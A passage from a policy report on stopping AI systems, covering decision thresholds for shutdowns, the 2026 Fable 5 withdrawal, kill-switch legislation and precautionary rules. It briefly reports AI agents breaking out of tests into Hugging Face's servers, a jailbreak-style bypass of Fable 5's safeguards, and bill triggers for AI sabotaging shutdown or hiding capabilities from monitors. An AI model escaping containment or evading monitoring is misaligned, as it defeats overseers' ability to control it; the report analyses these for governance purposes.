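Perez reports a kappa of 0.46 for this question, which implies that chance alone would produce about 63% agreement. On whether a stop was feasible, the models agreed in only 60% of cases, with a kappa of 0.32. The 80% figure for incidents without a stop is therefore more reliable than the breakdown of those incidents by whether people had the means to stop the system.

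Agreement does not prove that the answers are right, because both models can make the same mistake. Perez checked 24 cases they had agreed on and changed the answer in five. He had chosen harder cases on purpose, so the error rate across the whole set may be lower. Part of the pattern also comes from one of his rules, which classed harms from content such as deepfakes as lacking legal authority. A reader who thinks the main obstacle is that such content is hard to screen in advance would class many cases as technical instead.

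The database also contains few faults that somebody caught early. Suppose 1,000 systems go wrong, and operators quietly stop 900 of them before anyone outside notices. If the other 100 become public and operators stop only 20 of them, 80% of the cases in the database will be ones that nobody stopped, although operators stopped 92% of the 1,000. An operator therefore cannot use Perez's figure to estimate how likely the next stop is to succeed.

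### Deciding when the evidence is good enough

The 340 unused stops are a reminder that having a switch does not settle when to use it. Perez treats the evidence that justifies a stop as a separate matter from the technical means of making one. A simple rule helps with the first. If *p* is the probability that the system will do harm unless someone stops it, *L* is the loss a stop would avert, and *C* is the cost of stopping, then a stop is better than carrying on when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or

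*p* > *C* / *L*

Suppose stopping the invoice agent for an afternoon costs £200 in staff time and late payments, and would prevent £4,000 of duplicate payments if the agent is faulty. The bookkeeper should stop it if she thinks the chance of a fault is above 5%, even if she thinks it is probably working correctly.

This low threshold means that most justified stops will turn out to be unnecessary. Suppose the agent develops a fault on one working day in 200, and an alarm sounds on 90% of faulty days and 5% of normal ones. Over 2,000 days, the alarm will sound for nine of the ten faults and on about 100 normal days, so only about 8% of alarms will be genuine. Stopping every time is still worthwhile, because it costs about £21,800 and saves £36,000.

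People find such a rule hard to follow. After a run of needless stops, the bookkeeper may start to ignore the alarm, and people who depend on the agent may press her to ignore it. Making it cheaper to stop the agent would help more than urging her to stay alert. If she can hold new payments for a few minutes at a cost of £20, the threshold for stopping falls to 0.5% and each false alarm annoys her colleagues much less.

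One alarm may not justify halting a system that is expensive to stop. If stopping the agent cost £2,000, the probability of a fault would have to reach 50% to justify it, and a single alarm raises that probability to only 8%. If a second alarm with the same error rates also sounded, and its errors were independent of the first's, the probability would rise to about 62%. This is why it mattered that nobody at Hugging Face connected the signals from different tools. A second alarm would add much less if both were responding to the same harmless event.

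The bookkeeper can also check before she stops anything. If a check would settle the matter after *t* hours, she can expect to lose *p* × (*h* × *t* + *C*) by waiting, because only a real fault would do harm meanwhile and then need a stop. Stopping at once costs *C*. Waiting is better as long as

*t* < *C* × (1 − *p*) / (*p* × *h*)

If the chance of a fault is 8%, a stop costs £200 and a fault does £600 of harm an hour, a check is worthwhile if it takes her no more than about three hours and 40 minutes. If the agent lost £600 a minute, the limit would be less than four minutes, and an automatic cut-off would be the only practical choice.

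Evidence of a fault often arrives too slowly or is inconclusive, and a stop saves less the longer it is delayed. Someone who waits for proof may get it only when a stop is no longer worth making. If the £4,000 that a stop could save shrinks by £600 an hour, the probability of a fault needed to justify a £200 stop rises from 5% to about 9% after three hours and 50% after six.

OpenAI has partly addressed this problem with time limits. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors finding worrying activity, and expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the warning was false. It is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds. The pause rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, which seems right for a test that can resume later. It would be a poor rule for an agent monitoring patients,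 because a pause could itself cause serious harm.

The rule also depends on staff agreeing about what counts as a false warning. In June they correctly traced the alert to a cybersecurity test, in which agents are supposed to look for weaknesses, and this may have made the activity seem normal. A time limit would not have helped if staff had classed the activity as expected. OpenAI is now defining which behaviour requires escalation, including attempts to get past a boundary and unauthorised communication between agents.

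The threshold gives much less guidance for possible catastrophes. If a stop costs £1 million and might avert a loss of £100 billion, it is worth making whenever the chance of averting that loss is above one in 100,000. Nobody can estimate a probability that small from a few ambiguous alerts, and a cautious operator could justify stopping every day. The threshold works best for the ordinary faults of limited systems, where operators can measure false alarms and know roughly what each stop would cost and save.

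## Deciding who may order a shutdown

How much evidence justifies a stop depends on what the stop would cost and what harm it would prevent, and people count these differently. Suppose a fault in an AI service could cause $100 million of harm, and stopping the service would cost the provider $2 million and its customers $3 million. If everyone's losses count, a stop is worthwhile once the chance of harm passes 5%. A provider that would have to pay for only a tenth of the harm, and that ignores its customers' costs, will wait until the chance reaches 20%. An official whom the public would blame for a disaster, but who loses nothing from a needless stop, may act on almost any suspicion.

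This is a reason to give several people the power to order a stop, with limits suited to what each of them can see.

| Who orders the stop | What they can stop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Its own agent, with the agent's credentials and queues | Cannot see whether other customers have the same fault |
| Provider | Every instance on its machines | Loses revenue, and cannot see what customers depend on |
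| Infrastructure company, such as a cloud host or bank | The servers, accounts or connections it supplies | May not know whose agent it is, or what else will fail |
| Court | Whatever the parties before it control | Usually slow, and needs someone to bring a case |
| Government agency | Whatever the law allows, across many companies | May lack technical evidence, and may misuse the power |

Perez separates the question of whose knowledge counts from that of who has authority. A bookkeeper can recognise a forged invoice that the provider would never notice. The provider can see the same fault at hundreds of customers, each of whom thinks it is a one-off. A good rule would let the bookkeeper and the provider each act on what they know without waiting for the other.

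The evidence required should depend on how broad the stop is and how easily someone can undo it. Holding one company's payments for ten minutes should require little more than a suspicion, while withdrawing a model from everyone who uses it should require much more. A court can hear both sides before ordering a stop if harm builds up over months, but if it builds up over minutes, someone has to stop the system first and justify the decision afterwards.

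### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government tested how quickly a provider can switch off a hosted model. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Perez explains that Fable 5 was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, with added filters that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Only a small group of security specialists and infrastructure providers received Mythos 5, which had some safeguards lifted.

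The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June and took effect immediately. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it suspended access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore withdrew both models from everyone that day and left its other models running. Perez cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

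The government had asked for a partial stop but got a complete one because Anthropic could not separate the users it had to cut off from the rest. A provider that wants to cut off only some users has to build a way to identify them beforehand. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig similarly advises developers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality.

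Anthropic obeyed the order but disputed the reasons for it. The government's letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and it had reviewed a demonstration that turned up a few minor, previously known software flaws. It argued that other public models could find the same flaws, and that recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people for this reason would essentially end new releases if the same standard applied to every developer. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in this argument, but Perez notes that the directive is unpublished and its legal basis unstated, so outsiders cannot check the government's side.

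The models returned in stages. American Companies reports that the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a limited group of US organisations on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 became available worldwide on 1 July. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* adds that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments. The company had also trained a new filter, which blocked the technique in over 99% of tested attempts. At exactly 99%, about ten in 1,000 similar attempts would still succeed, so the return depended on a judgement that this rate was acceptable.

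The episode shows that a cooperative provider can withdraw a hosted model from a huge number of people within hours, and the same should hold for a much weaker model. The episode does not show that anyone could withdraw a system that resists or whose provider refuses. It also did not test a full shutdown, because the order restricted who could use the models and did not require Anthropic to stop running them.

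The episode settled even less about who may order a shutdown. The government used export controls, which are meant to keep sensitive technology from foreigners, to deal with a safeguard that might have failed for any user. Perez points out that an executive order on advanced AI, signed shortly before, did not specify who may halt a released model and explicitly withheld authority for a compulsory approval process. That same month, OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model under protest, at the government's request and on the basis of voluntary agreements. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

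### What the laws and bills would require

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to an ordinary engineering standard. As Perez quotes it, Article 14(4)(e) requires that people can interrupt a high-risk system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". The Act classes systems as high-risk mainly by their use, such as selecting job applicants, rather than how powerful they are. Perez objects that requirements like this one rarely name the people entitled to order a stop or the circumstances that would justify it. They also tend to leave a safe state undefined and to hold nobody responsible for a failure to act.

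California's SB 1047 would instead have regulated models by size, requiring developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to be capable of a "full shutdown". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The R Street Institute, a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation, quotes his complaint that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of AI systems, regardless of where people used them or how risky that was.

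Two years later, on 18 September 2026, Newsom reopened the question by signing an executive order. It told state agencies to report by 16 November on whether a stop mechanism was feasible, but did not impose one, according to The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026). Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) links his change of mind to public alarm after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their tests.

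The agencies' report recommends that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control, and would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system itself. None of this is binding unless the legislature passes it.

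The most detailed text is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would apply only to companies that offer others an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power and that earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security could revise these definitions annually.

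Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The department, when writing the detailed rules, would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability, or moving services that depend on the system to a backup or an earlier version.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and after determining that one of these had occurred:

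- Someone or something sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system did something its developer or operator did not intend, and this caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- The system concealed a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

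The harm threshold is high, but the last item has no minimum. Read literally, it would include a customer-service agent that closes complaints without solving them because it has learned to aim for a low number of open complaints. The bill requires any order to be proportionate, which should prevent a national shutdown in such a case, but it leaves the Secretary wide discretion.

A company that receives an order would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users where it can, and confirm that it has complied. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The Secretary would then have five days to reply, and silence would count as a refusal. The order would stay in force meanwhile, so a company could be shut down for a week before learning the result. It could also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days.

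A company could be fined $2 million a day for breaking the general rules and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The smallest company covered earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so the larger fine would be ruinous. A company earning $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, could pay it with less than 15% of its daily revenue. The department could also ask the Attorney General to take the company to court, which may be the more serious threat to the largest providers.

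By December 2026 the bill had made little progress. On 26 November, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that it was in the House Homeland Security Committee and that Lieu hoped to pass it before that Congress ended on 3 January. In September, Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, had reported plans for a similar Senate bill, with no timetable for a vote. On 4 December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus in Congress about which AI proposals could become law. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), saw bipartisan interest but thought divided government made the outcome uncertain.

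### Whether they would reach a weak agent or the Hugging Face break-in

Nearly all of these texts do not cover the manufacturer's invoice-paying agent, because its owner sells no AI and spends far less than $100 million on computing. If the agent uses a leading hosted model, an order to the model's provider could stop it as a side effect. Such an order would not stop the agent if it ran on a small open-weight model. In a news report reproduced by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, Lieu accepts that his bill, as written, would not affect open-weight models.

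The EU's article is the exception because whether it applies depends on how a system is used. An agent that pays a company's own invoices is probably not in high-risk use, but an equally weak agent that rejects job applicants would need a way to be stopped. Use seems the better test for systems of limited capability, because the harm they do depends more on what people let them do than on what they cost to train.

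It is less clear whether the House bill would cover the Hugging Face break-in, which prompted it. The bill covers an incident only if it happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the break-in began in a test. Anadolu Agency concludes that the incident was a warning and would not necessarily have triggered the proposed law. The break-in might still count, because the bill defines red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its faults) as testing in a controlled environment, and another company's live servers are not one. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and at least one of the models involved was not yet available to customers.

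Even if the break-in did count, an order would have come too late. Hugging Face had already ended the intrusion by the time OpenAI traced it to its own agents, and until then the government could not have known which company to order. The bill would also give a company 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. California's panel wants to shorten the state's equivalent deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, which is more useful but would not have helped here either. The panel's proposed shutdown power has a further gap, because OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing in July, which is different from refusing to act.

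| Text | Status in December 2026 | Invoice agent on a small model | Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | Enacted | Probably not, though other weak agents would be covered | Probably not, as an internal test |
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | No | Probably, but OpenAI could already stop its tests |
| California's order of 18 September | Signed, with no duties for companies | No | No, though it asked how to make companies report such incidents |
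| California's November recommendations | Not binding | Probably not | Perhaps, if OpenAI had refused to act |
| AI Kill Switch Act | In committee | No | Doubtful |

The House bill might not have authorised the June order either. Officials objected to a way of bypassing a safeguard, but nobody had shown that it had led to any harm. Under the bill, the Secretary could issue an emergency order on that ground only if the bypass also fitted one of the listed incidents. The sponsors claim in *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) that the bill addresses the problems behind both the June withdrawal and the break-in, but its wording may not cover either.

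Perez finds similar gaps elsewhere. He surveyed 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and only seven contain binding requirements about stopping a system. None gives a complete account of how several parties should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, or when the system may run again. Counting instruments gives a narrow rule the same weight as an EU-wide law, so the result does not measure how many systems have legal protection. But it suggests that most operators will find little guidance in the law.

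Perez would require everyone in a position to halt an agent to maintain a means of doing so, and would let authorities order infrastructure companies to interrupt one. Such an order fits the July case better than an order to a developer, because a cloud host can cut off a machine that is attacking others before anyone knows whose agent is running on it.

### Objections to a mandatory switch

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute argues in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* that, among other problems, such a law would create false assurance. He expects companies to do what the government requires and then stop competing on safety, and he doubts that officials could use the law quickly enough against a real intrusion. The July timeline supports his doubt about speed. His point about competition is weaker, because OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate despite the competition he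 wants to preserve.

Supporters reply that no US law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the existing arrangements are enough, but a legal duty to shut a model down does not ensure that a company is able to do it. The House bill requires an audit after a company reports that it has carried out an order, but faults should be found before a shutdown is needed. The bill gives the department general powers to investigate but does not require regular drills. California's recommendation that developers demonstrate their ability to shut down in an emergency is better on this point.

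A more serious worry is that a government could misuse the power to switch off a system used by hundreds of millions of people, either to silence a source of information or to punish a company that has displeased it. Thierer raises the constitutional protection of free speech. According to Reason, a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch" failed partly over fears of concentrated control.

In *AI is already too powerful* (2026), Lieu replies that the June order proves the need for a law. He argues that Washington had to improvise with a blunt trade measure and had no option between doing nothing and a shutdown that affected people around the world. He compares his bill to the laws that let agencies recall contaminated food, hazardous toys and defective cars.

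Lieu is right that the lack of a statute did not protect Anthropic from a sudden order with little explanation. But a statute is a safeguard only if it limits what officials can do. His bill requires consultation, proportionate action and a report to Congress, yet it sends the company's first appeal to the Secretary who issued the order and does not require the Secretary to show the company the evidence. California's proposal, with a stated standard of proof and quick access to a court, would restrain officials more.

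A shutdown order could also interrupt businesses that depend on the model, a concern raised in TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026). The sponsors point to the graduated response, and the bill requires the department to consider backups and the risk to critical infrastructure. However, a backup that is an older version of the same model may share the fault, and a hospital cannot arrange a substitute in 90 minutes. Customers need their own fallback whatever the law requires, since a provider can also fail or withdraw a product for commercial reasons.

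Critics of the 2010 proposal also feared creating a single point of failure, and the same objection applies to any switch that can stop a system many people use. Under the House bill, each company would run its own mechanism and carry out the order itself. The bill would not create a central button or give officials access to companies' servers, according to Anadolu Agency, so an attacker who broke into the government could not directly turn off every model. But an attacker could still break into one company's mechanism or forge an order. An urgent demand that arrives late on a Friday and gives no details looks much like a fraud, so a company needs an agreed way to verify the order before acting.

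Thierer's last objection is that American law does not bind Chinese developers, who could gain from restrictions on their American rivals. Supporters answer that a car with brakes can safely go faster. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network expects developers who can stop their agents to win customers from those who cannot. He may well be right about businesses choosing an agent for important work, but then providers already have a reason to build the switch. The comparison with brakes is also inexact, because drivers control their own brakes, while the disputed part of the bill gives control to the government.

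The sponsors cite an AI Policy Institute survey in which 86% of voters supported requiring companies to maintain a shutdown capability. The result shows strong support for having a switch, but it does not show that voters want the Secretary of Homeland Security to decide when to use it.

### Agreeing on the conditions for a restart

A law on stop orders also needs to say when they end. The House bill has no rule on when a system may run again, so a company that had fixed the fault would have to persuade the Secretary or win in court. California's proposal would have officials lift an order once the imminent danger has passed, and investigate after every order. The models' return in June was sensibly staged, but Anthropic and the government worked out the conditions for it while the models were already off.

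The main choice is what officials must prove and what the company must prove. If a shutdown order lapses after a fixed time unless officials renew it with fresh evidence, the company may restart a dangerous system because an overworked agency missed a deadline. If the order lasts until the company proves the system safe, a mistaken order may last indefinitely, because nobody can prove that a model has no remaining faults. A reasonable compromise is to require the company to show that it has found and fixed the particular fault that led to the shutdown, and to require officials to justify any longer delay. OpenAI's premature restart of its tests in July showed that finding the fault matters as much as fixing it.

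None of these texts will help the manufacturer, but it can settle the same questions on a single page. Any employee may hold the agent's new payments without giving a reason. The bookkeeper may also revoke the agent's credentials, and must tell the owner within an hour. Only the owner may restart the agent, and only after someone has identified the fault and the agent has stopped correctly in a trial on the practice accounts. For the first week after the restart, the agent may prepare payments only up to £500, and a person must release each one. If the owner is pressing to get the invoices paid, the accountant should sign off the restart instead.

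## Weighing a rule against building systems not shown to be safe

Before the manufacturer restarts its invoice-paying agent, somebody has to show that the agent is fit to run. A precautionary rule would require similar proof before anyone builds or releases a system. Supporters disagree about which systems the rule should cover and what would count as proof. Whether it affects systems of limited capability depends on both answers.

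### Three versions of the rule

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposes the strictest version of the rule. Taylor & Francis' *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*, an announcement of his book, reports his warning that nobody should develop AI without proof that people can control it. As worded, this rule covers even the weakest systems. Courthouse News' *Uncontrollable artificial technology could lead to catastrophe, according to new book* reports an equally broad call for companies and governments to stop developing AI.

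The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, proposed a milder version of this rule in its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Nearly 32,000 people signed the letter, which called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its general principle was that developers should build powerful systems only once people are confident that the effects will be good and the risks manageable, and that this confidence should increase with the size of a system's possible effects.

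The institute published a third version on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). It calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers will build it safely and controllably. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks.

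People who signed the statement describe it differently. Hardin quotes Stuart Russell, who calls it a demand for adequate safety measures and not a ban in the usual sense. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, calls it an unequivocal global ban. Whether these descriptions differ in practice depends on whether anyone can meet the statement's conditions. The second condition is public support, which is separate from safety because the public could reject a superintelligence that every scientist considered safe.

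### Which versions reach a limited system

Yampolskiy's own argument is much narrower than the wording of the announcement. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) starts from the custom in computer science of checking that a problem can be solved before investing in a solution. Yampolskiy finds no proof or rigorous argument that people can control an intelligence greater than their own, and he places the burden of proof on anyone who claims they can.

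He then argues that they cannot. Anything that controlled a superintelligence would have to be at least as intelligent, so people would first need to control another superintelligence, and so on without end. Nobody could predict all of a superintelligence's decisions without being equally intelligent. He also cites a proof that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether running it would harm people.

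These arguments leave more room for control than Yampolskiy suggests. The proof about every possible program does not rule out checking a particular one, and a designer needs only one that works. Control does not always require prediction. A bookkeeper can cap an agent's payments at £500 without knowing which invoice it will pay next. A superintelligence might find a way around the cap, but an agent of limited capability probably would not.

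Yampolskiy chose the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a solution to that would also cover easier cases. But failing to control a superintelligence would not show that a weak agent is uncontrollable. He accepts this, saying that narrow systems can be made safe because they have a finite number of choices, and gives the example of a noughts-and-crosses program whose code people can verify. He also notes that people may get several attempts at the easier problems but only one at the hardest.

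The invoice-paying agent is somewhere between these cases. It is weak, but it reads ordinary text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible sequences of 100 words, which is a finite number but far too many to test. The program around the model is a better candidate for proof, because it can only hold, release or reject a payment.

His recent advice also favours a narrow rule. According to the notes for *Don't Build Gods*, a 2026 episode of the podcast The Great Simplification, he wants developers to focus on tools for specific tasks. The episode also discusses a permanent ban on superintelligence instead of a pause. Someone who believes that proof of control is impossible would expect a ban that lasts until such proof arrives to be permanent too.

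The pause proposed in 2023 would not have affected the limited systems of that year. Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explain that it did not cover AI research in general or products already on the market. But GPT-4 was a leading model in 2023, and by late 2026 a hobbyist can probably run a better one on a gaming graphics card. The same pause today could cover fairly modest systems if officials judged models by their abilities. The FAQs suggest measuring the computation used in training instead, which would exempt many small models even if they outperformed GPT-4.

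The 2025 statement excludes limited systems by definition, but enforcing it could still affect them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describe how governments might do so. Their draft would prohibit training that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations, and would require approval and monitoring above 10²². A common estimate of the calculations needed is six times the number of weights times the number of pieces of text. For a model with eight billion weights and 15 trillion pieces of text, this gives

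6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 7 × 10²³

Developers would therefore need approval to train a model about as small as the two that Cullen and colleagues used in their shutdown experiments. Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and better methods keep yielding more capable models from the same amount of training. Existing models would remain available, so the manufacturer could keep its agent.

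The roboticist Rodney Brooks once challenged people who want to control AI research to name one person who would have to behave differently. The draft agreement meets this challenge because a developer planning a run above the limit would have to cancel it. Yampolskiy's broadest wording is much less clear on what a manufacturer must prove about an invoice agent, and to whom.

### Who has to prove what

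These rules resemble the precautionary principle in environmental law. Governments adopted a weak form of it in the Rio Declaration of 1992. They agreed that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. This form is weak because it does not require anyone to prove that an activity is safe.

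A group including scientists, lawyers and environmental campaigners wrote a stronger version, the Wingspread statement, in Wisconsin in 1998. It covers threats to human health or the environment even if the harm would not be serious or irreversible. It also puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity, but does not specify how much proof is enough.

The burden of proof determines what happens when evidence is missing. An untested agent stays off if its owner must show that it is safe, but runs if its critics must show that it is unsafe. The standard of proof determines how strong the evidence must be, so a rule that puts the burden on developers can still be easy to satisfy if the standard is low.

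*Shifting the burden of proof* argues that developers should have to show that their systems are safe. Under the practice it criticises, evaluators look for signs of danger, and a model counts as safe if they find none. A hurried evaluation therefore helps the developer, but it would delay the release if the developer had to show that the model was safe. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of US state policy, finds that policy reports often treat the adoption of AI as inevitable and discuss only how to manage the harms. It presents the precautionary principle as an alternative.

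Developers also usually know more about their models than regulators do. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) identifies this as the reasoning behind many proposals to shift the burden of proof. But it proves that the approach can work fully only for some kinds of regulation, and that regulators must accept trade-offs in the others.

There is less agreement about the standard. In *Max Tegmark vs Dean Ball*, a debate published by Shapira, Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, compares superintelligence to medicines, cars and aircraft, whose makers must satisfy independent experts that the benefits outweigh the harms. In its 2023 letter, the institute asked for a stricter standard, that systems be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". But the precedent in the letter's footnote, an international principle that AI systems should not pose unreasonable safety risks, is easier to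 meet. Yampolskiy says there is no such thing as partial safety where extinction is possible.

| Rule | What it covers | Who carries the burden | Proof needed | Would it stop the invoice agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration | Threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage | Not stated | Officials may act without full certainty of harm | No |
| Wingspread statement | Threats to health or the environment | Whoever proposes the activity | Not stated | No |
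| Yampolskiy's widest wording | All AI | Developers | Proof of control | Yes |
| 2023 letter | Powerful systems, with a pause above GPT-4 | Developers | Confidence that rises with the possible effects | Not in 2023, but perhaps a new model for it now |
| 2025 statement | Superintelligence | Whoever wants to lift the prohibition | Scientific consensus, plus public support | No |

### Harm that nobody can undo

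The best reason to make developers show that a system is safe before they build it is that some mistakes are permanent. If people build a system that permanently takes control from them, they cannot correct the mistake. If they wrongly block a safe system, they lose only the benefits of having it sooner, because they can still build it later.

Scher and colleagues apply this reasoning to superintelligence. They think humanity could probably survive AI-assisted wars, attacks and economic upheaval, but could not recover from losing control to AI. They consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable and point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are far less likely and would kill far fewer people.

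The argument depends on such a disaster being likely enough to matter. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) identifies a difficulty with precautionary rules in a different setting, the welfare of AI systems that might be sentient. Such a rule needs a probability threshold, but deep uncertainty can make it impossible to say whether a system is above or below it.

Estimates of the danger from advanced AI vary widely. Scher and colleagues cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%. The Great Simplification lists odds of extinction above 99%, though it describes that figure as a claim of impossibility rather than a calibrated forecast. People who disagree this much can still reach the same decision. A rule that takes effect at a 1% risk would apply on either estimate, and only someone who puts the danger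 below 1% would have reason to object.

A system of limited capability has a negligible chance of causing extinction, but some of its effects may still be permanent. It could delete the only copy of a database or contribute to a patient's death. Its developer also cannot recall its weights once they are published. A weak model may therefore need less proof of safety if its developer can withdraw it than if anyone can download it.

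### Whether precaution forbids inaction too

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong precautionary principle gives no guidance because every option carries risks. Banning a new medicine may protect patients from its side effects but expose them to the disease it would have treated. A principle that forbids every risky choice therefore forbids the ban as well. He thinks the principle seems to give an answer only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

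The same is true of an agent that monitors patients. It might miss an emergency, but the patients may have no other monitoring. A rule that considers only the danger of the agent missing an emergency could leave patients worse off.

Defenders of precaution can reply that the rule should apply only when the possible harm on one side is much worse and cannot be undone. Sunstein himself has defended special precautions against catastrophes. The European Commission's 2000 version, as summarised in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026), requires that inaction be riskier than proportionate preventive measures. Limiting the rule this way answers the objection but makes precaution much more like an ordinary comparison of advantages and disadvantages, with extra weight on permanent harm.

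### The cost of waiting

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that refusing to build superintelligence could itself be disastrous. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a well-behaved superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal.

His simplest model assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, they would have 1,400 years, which is the life expectancy of someone whose risk of dying stays at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's. If launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, it increases average life expectancy when

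(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence extended life by only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

People could also delay the launch while researchers make it safer. Bostrom's formula for the best launch date implies that they should wait until the risk falls to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

Here *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, 1/40 and 1/1,400, and *r* is the continuous rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk starts at 20%, the formula gives these results:

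| Share of the remaining risk removed each year | Highest risk worth accepting at launch | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2 years 7 months |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1 year 3 months |

The top row is the hardest to reconcile with a precautionary rule. When safety research makes little progress, launching at once is optimal in the model because waiting achieves so little, but a precautionary rule would require the longest wait in that case.

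Much of the disagreement is over whose lives count. Bostrom includes only people alive now, for whom a delay can be fatal. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept much less risk, because extinction would prevent them from existing and a delay of a few years would do them little harm. The model also largely assumes the benefits. Nobody has shown that superintelligence would let people live for 1,400 years, so it seems fair to ask for evidence of the benefits as well as the safety.

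Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any policy. In an online discussion also titled *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reply that appears to be his adds that he would not endorse the paper's perspective all things considered. A critic in that discussion expects people to cite the paper in favour of moving faster anyway. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

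Limited systems offer smaller benefits, but those benefits are easier to establish. If a simple tool for reading medical scans would save 100 lives a year, delaying it six months for a safety review would lead to 50 deaths that the tool would have prevented. The review would be worthwhile only if it could be expected to prevent more than 50 deaths.

### Learning about safety by building

A further objection is that researchers cannot learn enough about a system's safety before it exists. Bostrom expects safety work to advance very quickly in the first weeks or months after researchers have the real system, then somewhat more slowly for about a year. He therefore favours reaching the capability quickly and being prepared to pause before full deployment.

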